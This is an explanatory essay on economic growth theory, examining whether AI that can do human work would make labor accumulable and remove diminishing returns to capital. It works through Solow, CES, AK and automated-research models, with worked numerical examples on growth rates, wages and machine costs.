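# The argument that AI makes labor accumulable and removes diminishing returns to capital

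## Why capital alone runs into diminishing returns

In the theory of economic growth, capital alone runs into diminishing returns because an economy can turn part of its output into new machines but not into new workers. As the number of machines per worker rises, each extra machine adds less to output. If AI systems and robots could do the work that people do, investment would increase labor as well as capital, and accumulating capital could be enough to keep output growing, perhaps at an ever faster rate.

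Capital here means the stock of produced equipment, including buildings, lathes, trucks, computer chips and robots. Labor means human work. An input is accumulable when its stock grows as people invest output in it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies the word to labor in a future where investment can add digital workers to the human ones. For now, labor is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the same work. Debates about the argument tend to conflate three questions: whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the premises hold today, and how soon they could hold. Answering any of them starts with a theory from the 1950s.

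### What a second machine adds

Growth theory represents an economy with a production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives output Y for every combination of capital K and labor L. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020) justify this assumption in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* by imagining a second earth with all its workers and equipment, which would presumably double world output. The assumption leaves out anything that people cannot duplicate, such as land.

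The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas production function, such as Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. With this function, one worker with one machine makes 1 unit of output. A second machine raises that to 1.26 units and a third to 1.44, so the second adds about a quarter of a unit and the third less than a fifth. Two workers with two machines make exactly 2 units. The function therefore has constant returns to scale, but returns to capital still diminish when machines are added without more workers to use them. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer is worth less than the first two to someone with two hands.

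Marginal products also affect incomes, because competing firms pay for each input roughly what its last unit adds to output. Under constant returns to scale, these payments add up to total output. The labor share is the fraction that goes to human work. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the exponents equal the shares, one third for capital and two thirds for labor. These are close to the long-run shares in rich countries.

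### Investment against depreciation

Before the mid-1950s, the leading growth models, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that a unit of output needs fixed amounts of capital and labor. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled being bothered by the implication that a country with spare labor could double its growth rate by doubling the share of income it saved. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) instead lets firms vary the number of machines per worker. Each additional machine per worker then adds less output than the one before, so saving a larger share of income raises the growth rate only temporarily.

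In the textbook form of the model, people invest a share s of output each year (the saving rate) and a share d of the capital stock wears out (the depreciation rate):

change in K = sY − dK

This example uses the production function above, with technology fixed, one unit of labor, and illustrative rates of 20 percent for saving and 5 percent for depreciation. An economy that starts with K = 1 produces 1, invests 0.20 and loses 0.05 to wear, so its capital grows by 15 percent in the year and its output by about 5 percent. By the time K reaches 4, output is only 1.59. Investment is then 0.32 and wear is 0.20, so capital grows by about 3 percent. At K = 8, output is 2, and investment and wear are both 0.40. The economy has reached its steady state, where all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital and growth stops.

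Doubling the saving rate to 40 percent moves the resting point to a capital stock of about 22.6 and output of 2.83. The country ends up 41 percent richer and then stops growing again. In general, as Solow said in his lecture, a permanent rise in saving raises the level of output and speeds growth for a while, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

In the 1956 paper, Solow set up the accounting slightly differently. He measured output net of the replacement of worn capital and let the labor force grow at a steady rate n, so new investment had to equip new workers instead of replacing old machines. Capital per worker settles at the level where saving is just enough to equip the new workers, and output per worker then stays constant.

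Output per worker has nonetheless grown. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The standard explanation is technology that makes labor more productive, which enters the production function as a multiplier B on the number of workers: Y = F(K, BL). If B rises by 2 percent a year, capital can grow at the same rate without outgrowing the effective workforce, BL, so its marginal product need not fall. Output, capital and wages then all grow at the same rate, and the labor share stays constant. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later, shorter review with the same title as their guide, Trammell and Korinek (2023) say that rich countries have improved this kind of technology by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. They add that inventors should have favored it because capital grows along with output and labor doesn't,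 which makes it more profitable to make scarce labor more productive.

Growth accounting, which splits output growth among its sources, suggests that added capital explains only a small share of growth. US output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow attributed about seven eighths of the increase to technical change, broadly defined, and the rest to more capital per hour. In later estimates that Solow quotes, Edward Denison attributed to capital 12 percent of the growth of US business output from 1929 to 1982. The method uses market prices as a stand-in for marginal products, and Solow asked readers to trust only the orders of magnitude.

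One complication is that much new technology arrives inside new equipment, so a country that invests little may get it late. Solow expected a model with this feature to fit the data better than his first one, but Denison found that it did not. Edward Wolff's figures for seven large economies from 1880 to 1979 show faster technical progress where investment was faster, though Solow noted that the causation could run the other way. Even if investment does speed up technical progress, the gain comes from newer kinds of machine, and adding more copies of the old ones would still run into the limit in the worked example.

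### The elasticity of substitution

How strong that limit is depends on how well capital can substitute for labor. Economists measure this with the capital–labor elasticity, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more capital per worker, σ is 0.5. Capital and labor are called gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

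The workhorse formula keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs, hence its name, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. With labor fixed, and with Y₀ and K₀ for the starting levels of output and capital, it reads

Y/Y₀ = [π(K/K₀)^ρ + (1 − π)]^(1/ρ)

where π is capital's share of income at the start and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is the substitution parameter. So ρ is negative for gross complements, zero at σ = 1 (where the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas), and 1 for perfect substitutes. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, use this "normalized" version, which measures every quantity against a starting point, because its parameters then have a direct economic meaning.

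Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, shows what goes wrong without normalization. Suppose a goldsmith spends equal amounts on gold and skilled labor. With σ = 2, the supposed share parameter for gold in the unnormalized formula is 1/11 if the gold is weighed in grams and 100/101 if it is weighed in tonnes. The true share is one half in both cases. In the normalized formula, we can safely take π from the national accounts, and a third is a reasonable figure.

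The table applies the formula with π = 1/3. Labor and technology don't change.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Output with unlimited capital | Capital's share of income at 10 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.15 | 4.64 | no ceiling | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.96 | 16 | no ceiling | 61% |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 4 | 34 | no ceiling | 83% |

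*Author's own arithmetic. Output is a multiple of its starting level; the income shares assume that each input earns its marginal product.*

At σ = 0.5, multiplying the number of machines by ten raises output by 43 percent, and another tenfold increase adds less than 5 percent to that. With ρ = −1, the capital term shrinks toward zero as K grows, so output approaches a limit of 1/(1 − π), or 1.5 times its starting level. Near that limit, workers already have almost all the equipment they can use.

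Capital's share of income falls in the same row, from a third to a twentieth. Trammell compares the owners of capital to people who own the wells in a desert. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but its price falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, so their combined income falls. Trammell and Korinek use this effect to make a second argument against capital as the main source of past growth. Capital per worker has risen enormously. If σ is below one and nothing else had changed, capital's share should have shrunk, but it has stayed at roughly a third. Technology that multiplies labor explains both the steady growth and the steady share.

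Growth can still stop in the rows with no ceiling. At σ = 1, output can in principle grow without bound, but each unit of capital yields less and less, and depreciation halts growth at a finite capital stock, as in the worked example. When σ is above 1, output per unit of capital never falls below a floor, and growth lasts if investment at that floor still exceeds depreciation. Solow's founding 1956 paper already includes an example in which capital alone can drive growth. It has σ = 2, and if saving is high enough and capital productive enough, capital and output per worker rise forever without reaching a steady state.

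A high elasticity is not enough to sustain growth, though. In an economy that starts with capital worth three years of output, the floor at σ = 2 is about 0.037 units of output a year per unit of capital. At that floor, saving 20 percent of output would replace only about 0.7 percent of the capital stock a year while 5 percent wore out, so growth would stop. Most estimates also put today's σ at or below one.

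### When output is proportional to capital

In an AK economy, output is proportional to capital, Y = AK, where A is the output per unit of capital per year. Doubling the machines doubles output however many there are already, so returns to capital don't diminish. The capital stock grows at the rate sA − d, where s is the saving rate and d the depreciation rate, as long as those numbers stay the same. A higher saving rate therefore raises growth permanently, which the Solow model rules out. Economists took up such models in the 1980s and 1990s to explain long-run growth. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, Solow called exactly constant returns to capital "a highly special, pinpoint assumption" with little evidence or theory behind it, and he thought approximately constant returns would not be enough.

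He was perhaps too strict on the last point for the present purpose. If output rose with the 0.95th power of capital, a tenfold increase in capital would cut output per unit of capital by only 11 percent. Growth would fade eventually, but that could take a very long time. The complaint about missing theory is more serious, and the AI argument helps address it. Under constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles output. If machines can do all the work, they are the only input that matters, so constant returns to scale become constant returns to capital.

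An earlier theorem by Solow and Paul Samuelson seemed to guarantee a balanced growth path under constant returns, yet some versions of Solow's 1956 model had none. Solow himself explained in a footnote that the theorem covers economies in which every good helps to make every other, but in his model "capital cannot be used to produce labor."

### First land, then labor

Labor has been a reproducible input before. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes the Malthusian economy before the Industrial Revolution with the production function Y = A F(T, L), where T is land, L is labor, and A now stands for the level of technology, which barely changed. More output fed more people, so the workforce grew with production. Because the amount of land was fixed, each additional worker added less output than the one before, and the population rose until the marginal product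 of labor had fallen to subsistence level. Labor had diminishing returns, as capital does in the Solow model. Land was the valuable thing to own, and an additional worker was dispensable in purely economic terms.

In the industrial age the function became Y = A F(K, L), a coarse simplification that leaves out land entirely. Capital could be multiplied and technology advanced quickly, but population grew too slowly to keep up with either. Labor became the bottleneck, and its scarcity pushed wages up. Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, according to Korinek (2024) in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. For an age of AI that can do any human work, Korinek writes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is a stock of computing power and robots that substitutes for people one for one but, unlike people, can be manufactured.

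## Theory: growth when machines can do all of labor's work

Once people can manufacture a substitute for workers, a simple sum can describe production. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek begin with perfect substitution between capital and labor:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines that work without people, L is the number of workers, and B is the output of one worker per year. A is machine productivity, the output of one machine per year. If we measure output in units that are each just enough to make one machine, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

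### Machines that build machines

To find out how fast this economy grows, put the sum into the Solow model's rule for capital, change in K = sY − dK, and divide by K:

growth rate of K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term represents the machines that people add by saving part of what workers produce. With B and L fixed, it shrinks toward zero as the stock of machines grows. The other terms don't depend on K. Capital growth therefore falls toward sA − d, whereas in the Solow model without technical progress it falls toward zero. Output growth also approaches sA − d, because nearly all output eventually comes from machines. The labor share, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero.

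All this requires sA to be greater than d, which means the part of a machine's output that people invest must exceed the machine's wear. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year and people save 25 percent of output, a machine has to produce more than a fifth of its cost every year. If it produces less, the economy settles at a finite stock of machines.

Above the threshold, output and labor's share of it change quickly. Suppose saving and wear stay at those rates, A = 1, and the economy starts with no machines. Its workers together produce 1 unit a year. Output grows by 25 percent in the first year, and growth then slows toward sA − d, or 20 percent. Output is about 7.5 units after ten years and about 48 after twenty. The workers still produce 1 unit a year, so their share of output is 13 percent after ten years and 2 percent after twenty.

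When human workers also become more productive, the economy has two possible sources of growth. In the 2023 version of the review, Trammell and Korinek show that the slower source determines the growth rate when capital and labor are gross complements, and the faster one does when they are gross substitutes. If B rises by 2 percent a year, as it has in rich countries, machines speed up long-run growth only if sA − d exceeds 2 percent, which requires A above 0.28 at the same saving and depreciation rates. If machines are less productive than that, output keeps growing at 2 percent and the labor share settles at a positive level. Perfect substitution by itself therefore does not guarantee faster growth or a vanishing labor share.

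*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output data, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could expand with no other improvement in technology. By its estimate, the economy could double in about a year at the fastest, or in about two years with moderate saving. If people reinvest everything, doubling in a year requires an A of about 1, so A = 1 corresponds to the paper's maximum. That maximum is for an economy that has concentrated production in the industries that matter most for making more machines. The machines in use today are much less productive when we count only what they add themselves.

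The calculation also treats all output as one good, which people can either consume or install as a machine. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines without help, but making consumer goods still takes people. If capital and labor are gross complements in consumer goods, the fast-growing stock of machines does little for consumers, because labor is still the bottleneck. If production of consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas, with an exponent of one third on capital, consumption grows at a third of the rate of the capital stock. If the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year, consumption grows by nearly 7 percent, and workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. Rapid growth with a constant labor share is therefore possible, but only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in consumer goods is exactly one, which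 is why Trammell and Korinek set the case aside.

### When machines are close but imperfect substitutes

Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption, and the argument can do without it. What it does need is that output per unit of capital stops falling before it gets too low. Dividing the normalized CES formula by K gives

Y/K = (Y₀/K₀) × [π + (1 − π)(K/K₀)^(−ρ)]^(1/ρ)

where π is again capital's share of income at the start. When σ is above one, ρ is positive, so the term with K in it fades as capital accumulates. What remains is the floor on output per unit of capital:

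lowest Y/K = π^(1/ρ) × Y₀/K₀

When σ is one or less, there is no floor. An elasticity above one is therefore necessary for capital alone to sustain growth, but it isn't sufficient, because capital growth tends to s × floor − d and this must be positive. (If the elasticity changes as capital piles up, what counts is that it stays above one by some margin.)

The earlier example with σ = 2 failed this test. To see how the answer changes with σ, take the same economy, with capital worth three years of output, a capital share of one third and depreciation of 5 percent, but with a saving rate of 25 percent. The floor must now be above 0.20, because at 0.20 saving only just covers depreciation (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05).

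| σ | Floor on Y/K | Rise in machine productivity needed for lasting growth | Long-run growth if machine productivity rises ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.012 | more than 16-fold | none |
| 2 | 0.037 | more than 5.4-fold | 3.3% a year |
| 5 | 0.084 | more than 2.4-fold | 14% a year |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.11 | more than 1.8-fold | 20% a year |

*Author's own arithmetic, with labor and its productivity fixed. A ninefold rise brings A from 0.11 to 1 in the case of perfect substitutes.*

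Even if machines are perfect substitutes for labor, growth eventually stops if their productivity stays at its initial level. Capital earns a third of output and the stock is worth three years of output, so each unit of capital adds a ninth of a unit of output, or 0.11, a year. Under perfect substitution, it adds that much however many machines there are. But saving a quarter of this added output replaces less than 3 percent of the capital that produced it, while 5 percent wears out each year. Growth stops when capital reaches 2.5 times its original level and output reaches 1.5 times.

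For capital alone to be sufficient, AI would have to let machines replace people and make those machines productive relative to what they cost to build. Machines that are less complete substitutes for people can compensate by being cheaper, but only up to a point. At σ = 1.5, even a ninefold improvement isn't enough.

The condition is much older than the debate about AI. In a chapter of *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky, 2004), John Pitchford works it out for every value of σ, in a model where labor grows and capital doesn't wear out. Output per worker can rise without limit in this model only if saving out of the lowest possible output per unit of capital outpaces the growth of the labor force. Özkaya (2022), in *The Elasticity of Substitution and Economic Growth Rate*, traces the same condition to Solow's 1956 example with σ = 2. If machines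 also wear out, the saving has to cover their replacement as well as the growth of the labor force.

Pitchford pointed out that when σ is above one, a higher saving rate can carry an economy over the threshold beyond which saving affects long-run growth as it does in an AK economy. He also showed that growth in such an economy falls toward its long-run rate from above, so it is never slower than that rate. He warned that σ alone doesn't determine which side of the threshold an economy is on, because that also depends on how productive capital is. A modern estimate of σ below one therefore counts against capital-driven growth under present technology, but an estimate above one isn't enough to establish it.

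### Better machines and accelerating growth

So far A has been a fixed number, and growth settles at a constant rate. If machines also get better, growth accelerates. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take an economy where machines perform every task, so that Y = AK, and let A rise at a steady rate g_A. Output then grows for two reasons, since there are more machines and each one produces more:

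growth rate of Y = g_A + sA − d

The middle term contains A itself, so it keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any date. Imperfect substitutes lead to the same result, because the floor on output per unit of capital rises in proportion to A. If A rises without limit, any economy with σ above one will eventually cross the threshold.

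How much the acceleration matters depends on how fast A rises. If A starts at 1 and rises by 2 percent a year, with the same saving and depreciation rates, growth starts at 22 percent and takes 35 years to reach 47 percent. By then output would be more than ten thousand times its original level, and growth would probably have run into some physical limit. Nearly all of the growth in that case comes from machines copying themselves. If A rose by 20 percent a year, growth would go from 40 to 65 percent in under four years, and improvements in the machines would matter almost from the start.

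Incentives give a reason to expect A to rise. They have favored inventions for scarce labor, but this reverses when machines can do labor's work. Labor then no longer holds back capital, the plentiful input, so making machines that replicate faster becomes profitable. This argument doesn't establish how fast A would rise, and the history of rising B offers little help with that. A might also approach a ceiling, in which case growth would level off at a high but constant rate.

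These growth rates also may not match growth in gross domestic product, because Y is a quantity of a single good, whereas statisticians have to add up many goods, including new ones. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that once new goods are introduced, theory alone gives little indication of how full automation would affect measured growth.

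### Automated research

In the Type I case, the number of machines doesn't affect how fast technology improves. If machines also do research, more capital speeds up improvement, which in turn brings more capital. This loop can produce what Aghion and colleagues call a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time.

Suppose, for example, that technology improves by 2 percent a year at first, and that its rate of improvement is always proportional to its level. The first doubling takes 25 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because improvement is twice as fast, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Nothing physical can follow this path to the end, as Trammell and Korinek acknowledge in their earlier guide. They do take seriously the possibility that growth resembles such a path for a while, until something like land or energy limits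 it.

Surprisingly, this can happen even when σ is exactly one and people remain essential. Write Z for the general level of technology, and suppose that

Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α)

growth rate of Z is proportional to K^ξ / Z^β

The exponents α and ξ measure how much capital contributes to production and to research. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. With the number of people fixed, output becomes infinite in finite time if

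ξ/(1 − α) > β

The condition comes from following a 1 percent improvement in technology through the feedback loop. The improvement raises output, which funds more capital, which raises output again. Once capital has fully adjusted, it is 1/(1 − α) percent larger. The extra capital speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α) percent, while the harder problems slow it down by β percent. If ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β, each advance makes the next one come sooner.

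Aghion and colleagues interpret α and ξ as the fractions of tasks that machines have taken over in production and in research. If all three exponents are one half, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so automating half of production and half of research would be enough to meet it. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people would limit growth. When machines can do all of production, α is 1 and the left side has no upper limit. Any contribution of capital to research is then enough, however quickly ideas get harder to find.

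The last step of the published proof of the condition was wrong. Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) adds a shorter one, which the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025 when Jones gave it the problem as a test. The shorter proof replaces K and Z with powers of themselves, chosen so that diminishing returns drop out of each equation. This leaves two quantities that each drive the other's growth, and the strength of this feedback is the product of two exponents. Output becomes infinite in finite time when that product is above one, which is the original condition, so the correction doesn't change the economics. Depreciation can't prevent this outcome, because it grows only in proportion to capital while the feedback grows faster.

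It is much less clear whether the condition would hold in practice. Trammell and Korinek draw on estimates of the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much faster technology improves when research effort grows. If machines did all the research, ξ would equal λ, and the condition would become λ/β > 1 − α. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put the ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole, so capital's exponent in production would have to exceed two thirds, about twice its present value. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu get about three fifths after allowing for a decline in the average ability of researchers as their numbers grew. That would lower the required exponent to two fifths, not far above today's one third. Which estimate is the better guide remains an open question, but there is a case for the higher one here, because people could run many copies of the best AI researcher instead of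 hiring less able ones.

For semiconductors the ratio looks more like five, and for software it also seems to be above one. Taken at face value, those figures would allow explosive growth from automated research even if production always needed people. But they leave out ideas that these industries borrow from others, and an economy can't run on chips and software alone. Research may also depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, or on knowledge that people gain only by making and using things. And because an inventor profits from an idea only until a better one replaces it, few firms would pay for research if replacements came almost immediately.

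Even where the loop is too weak to sustain itself, automating research could bring a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that software as capable and efficient as the human brain would let the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human ones. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. Such a burst could lead to machines that do all other work too. Still, they consider automated production the more dependable route to faster growth. It needs only machines that can replace workers and reproduce fast enough, whereas the effect of automated research alone depends on several quantities that nobody has measured well.

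### What happens to wages

Wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls, provided output grows fast enough. Under perfect substitution, though, adding machines doesn't raise wages. One more worker adds B to output however many machines there are, so the wage equals B and stays fixed if B does. In the example with A = 1, output after twenty years was 48 times its original level, but the wage had not changed. Workers would earn more only if they owned some of the machines or if something else made them more productive.

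With imperfect substitution, wages rise because workers still do some things better than machines, and those things become more valuable as machines become abundant. In the CES case with B fixed, the wage grows at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker. If σ = 2 and output per worker grows a hundredfold, the wage grows tenfold and the labor share falls from two thirds to one fifteenth. If σ = 5, the wage grows only 2.5-fold for the same growth in output.

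Greater substitutability thus speeds up growth but gives workers a smaller share of it. In the example where machine productivity rises ninefold, raising σ from 2 to 5 makes output grow four times as fast, but eventual wage growth rises only from 1.7 to 2.8 percent a year. Wage growth peaks at about 3 percent, when σ is between 3 and 4, and then declines to zero as the two inputs approach perfect substitutes. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but they show that wages can grow faster when machines are closer substitutes for workers.

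Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing workforce, wages return to their earlier level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing workers as a group must gain, although those who do what the newcomers are best at may lose. The underlying general result is that, with constant returns to scale and only two inputs, more capital either raises the marginal product of labor or leaves it unchanged. A third input in fixed supply, such as land, removes this guarantee.

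Wages can fall even in an economy with only capital and labor, because people need equipment to work with and better robots draw capital away from it. Trammell and Korinek show this with a model in which robots can produce output alone, with each unit of capital yielding A, or people can produce it with equipment under a Cobb-Douglas function. Owners put their capital wherever it earns more, so when A rises they move capital from workers' equipment to robots until the remaining equipment earns the same return as robots.

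At the resting point of the Solow example, one unit of labor works with 8 units of capital and produces 2. The wage is two thirds of that, or 1.33, and the last unit of capital adds about 0.08 a year. If engineers then develop a robot that yields 0.33 a year, it is profitable to turn 7 of the 8 units of capital into robots. Total output rises by two thirds, from 2 to 3.33, but the worker, left with one unit of equipment, now produces 1 and earns 0.67, half the earlier wage. If the robot yielded 1 a year instead, output would be 8.4 and the wage would be 0.38.

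In reality this would take time, because owners can't convert existing equipment into robots. They would let it wear out and buy robots instead of replacing it. Better robots lower the wage, but once owners have divided their capital in the most profitable way, adding more robots of the same quality does not. As robots keep improving, wages rise only if workers' own productivity B grows fast enough. When capital's exponent is one third, B has to grow more than half as fast as A. With B growing at the usual 2 percent a year, wages would fall if robots improved by more than 4 percent a year.

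*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds a similar division in a model with a separate stock of AI capital. Better AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI is above a certain threshold, and Yango considers an elasticity that high empirically implausible. This may well be right for the technology that existing estimates cover. But the argument here concerns machines that can do everything workers do, and for those the elasticity would be above the threshold by assumption.

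## Theory: the cost of machines, scarce land and the saving rate

Machines that could do everything workers do would have no effect on growth if they cost too much to build. They would also need land, energy and materials, which are hard to increase through investment, and people would have to keep investing in the machines.

### When machines are worth building

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modeled an economy where machines able to replace people are possible from the start, but nobody buys them until they become cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek use a simpler version of the model:

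Y = A × (zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

In this formula, A is the general level of technology, not machine productivity. Owners use a share z of the capital stock as equipment, such as trucks and tools, and the rest as machines that do people's jobs. A machine that does the work of one person costs 1/θ units of capital, so one unit of capital buys θ such machines.

Suppose that all capital is equipment. One more unit of it adds αY/K to yearly output. The same unit spent on machine workers would add θ workers, each of whom adds (1 − α)Y/L. Machine workers are the better investment when θ(1 − α)Y/L exceeds αY/K, which rearranges to

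K/L > α/((1 − α)θ)

With α = 1/3, the right side is half the cost of a machine worker, so in an economy with $200,000 of capital per worker, owners would switch when a machine worker costs less than $400,000. At $400,000, a machine worker earns the same return as equipment. If capital is worth three years of output, each worker produces about $67,000 a year and earns about $44,000, and equipment earns 11 percent of its cost each year. A machine worker that costs $400,000 and earns $44,000 a year also returns 11 percent.

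After the switch, owners put a third of each additional unit of capital into equipment and two thirds into machine workers. The number of workers now grows along with the equipment, so returns to capital stop diminishing. Growth still lasts only if the machines produce enough to cover their own depreciation, which requires them to cost well under $400,000.

| Cost of a machine worker | Machine productivity (including the equipment it uses) | Wage | Long-run growth |
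|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.11 | $44,000 | none |
| $166,000 | 0.20 | $33,000 | none |
| $50,000 | 0.44 | $22,000 | 6% a year |
| $15,000 | 1.0 | $15,000 | 20% a year |

*Author's own arithmetic for the economy in the example, with technology fixed, a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent.*

If a machine worker cost between $166,000 and $400,000, machine workers would be profitable but growth would still stop. Wages are lower when machine workers are cheaper because owners spend less on equipment for each worker, human or machine.

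Hanson adds that falling prices give buyers a reason to wait, because a machine that will be much cheaper next year has to earn back its loss of value as well as interest. If prices halve every two years, the break-even price in the example drops from $400,000 to roughly $100,000. The switch to machines could still be quick once it begins. In a version of Hanson's model with many kinds of job, machines go from doing 25 percent of them to 75 percent in four years. That result assumes the same fall in prices, growth in output per person of 22 percent a year, and a human advantage three times as large at the 75 percent point as at the 25 percent point.

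Countries with low wages would switch to machines later, because the switch depends on the cost of machines relative to labor. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, estimates the delay from this relative cost. If it is ten times higher in a poor country than in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the poor country automates about ten years later.

### AI workers on existing chips

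For work that needs only a computer, the hardware may already be cheap enough. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers. They assume that a human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second, which is Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, and that AI software could do the same work with no more computation. Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips run to the end of 2024, when the chips could perform about 3.9 × 10^21 computations per second, enough for 3.9 million virtual researchers. If that capacity kept growing 2.3-fold a year, the average since 2019, the number would pass 10 million by early 2026.

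That extrapolation seems to have held up. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, counting all chip makers, tripled in 2025. It also reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

At $400,000 each, 10 million virtual researchers would cost $4 trillion. The United States spent about $0.5 trillion on all information-processing equipment in 2024, so the chips almost certainly cost far less than $400,000 per researcher. The estimate of how much computing matches a human brain is less certain. If human-level work took a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would run only 100,000 researchers, though chip makers would make up the difference in five or six years at the recent growth rate.

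Physical work also requires robot bodies, which the estimate leaves out. Latham-Proença reports having no credible estimate of machine productivity for a capital stock that includes robots, data centers, power systems, factories and mines, so it is hard to say where in the table above a fully automated economy would start.

The switch can happen even if machines never get cheaper. In a growing economy, better technology raises wages and capital per worker, while the return on equipment stays roughly constant. Suppose a machine worker always costs $4 million. Owners would start building them when capital per worker reached $2 million, ten times the level in the example. At 2 percent growth a year, that would take about 115 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build machines capable of all work at any cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. If they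 are right, a lack of automation in economic data is evidence against an early switch, but not against an eventual one.

### Machines that people have to help build

The argument from rising wages assumes that the cost of a machine doesn't rise with wages. But it will rise if building the machine requires human labor. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out when the cost of robots doesn't rise with wages.

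In one example, a robot factory combines machines with labor, which either people or robots can supply. Machines and labor are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. However many machines the factory has, an hour of human work yields at most two hours of robot services. If a robot does ν hours of human work in an hour, an hour of robot work yields at most 2ν hours of robot services. When ν is above one half, robots can more than replace themselves, and their price relative to that of machines has an upper limit however high wages go. When ν is lower, robot makers can't do without people, and robots become more expensive as wages rise.

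Ray and Mookherjee call the first case self-replication. When self-replication fails, and capital and labor are gross complements in every industry, labor keeps a positive share of income. Robots that people build can still raise the ceiling on output, as Trammell and Korinek show in their earlier guide, but growth stops when output reaches that ceiling.

When self-replication holds, capital accumulation can sustain growth without technical progress, even though machines and labor are gross complements in the robot factory. Self-replication depends on how well robots do the work of people, which differs from the elasticity of substitution between labor and today's machines. A low estimate of that elasticity therefore doesn't settle whether self-replication is possible.

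Self-replication may also be possible only for capital goods, while consumer goods still take people. Suppose the capital stock grows at the constant rate sA − d, where A is again machine productivity, and consumer goods follow a Cobb-Douglas function:

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α)

With the number of workers fixed, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. Unlike in the Solow model, wear doesn't stop this growth, because the industry that makes machines has no diminishing returns. The labor share in consumer goods stays constant because the elasticity of substitution is one, so wages rise relative to the cost of using a machine exactly as fast as the number of machines per worker.

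If people and machines are gross complements in producing consumer goods, consumption stalls unless people become more productive. Nearly all the income from consumer goods would then go to workers, even as the number of machines kept growing.

An economy with many consumer goods could fall between these cases. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, machines can make some goods alone, while others always need people. In the long run, labor's share of income can't exceed the share of spending on goods that need people. These goods keep getting more expensive relative to the rest. If consumers respond by spending a shrinking share of their income on them, the labor share still falls to zero.

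### Land, energy and materials

Even self-replicating machines take up space and use energy and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek represent everything that people can't accumulate by a fixed input W, which they call land for short:

Y = A × F(K, L)^ᾱ × W^(1−ᾱ)

Here A is the general level of technology, ᾱ is the combined share of capital and labor in income, and 1 − ᾱ is land's share. Once machines can do all the work, F(K, L) eventually grows as fast as capital, because human workers make up an ever smaller part of it. With a constant saving rate, capital in turn grows as fast as output in the long run. Output growth therefore equals technology growth plus ᾱ times itself:

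g_Y = g_A + ᾱ × g_Y, so g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

With a land share of 5 percent and technology growth of 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year. Today only capital grows along with output, so capital's share of one third replaces ᾱ, and the same technology growth yields output growth of 1.5 percent a year.

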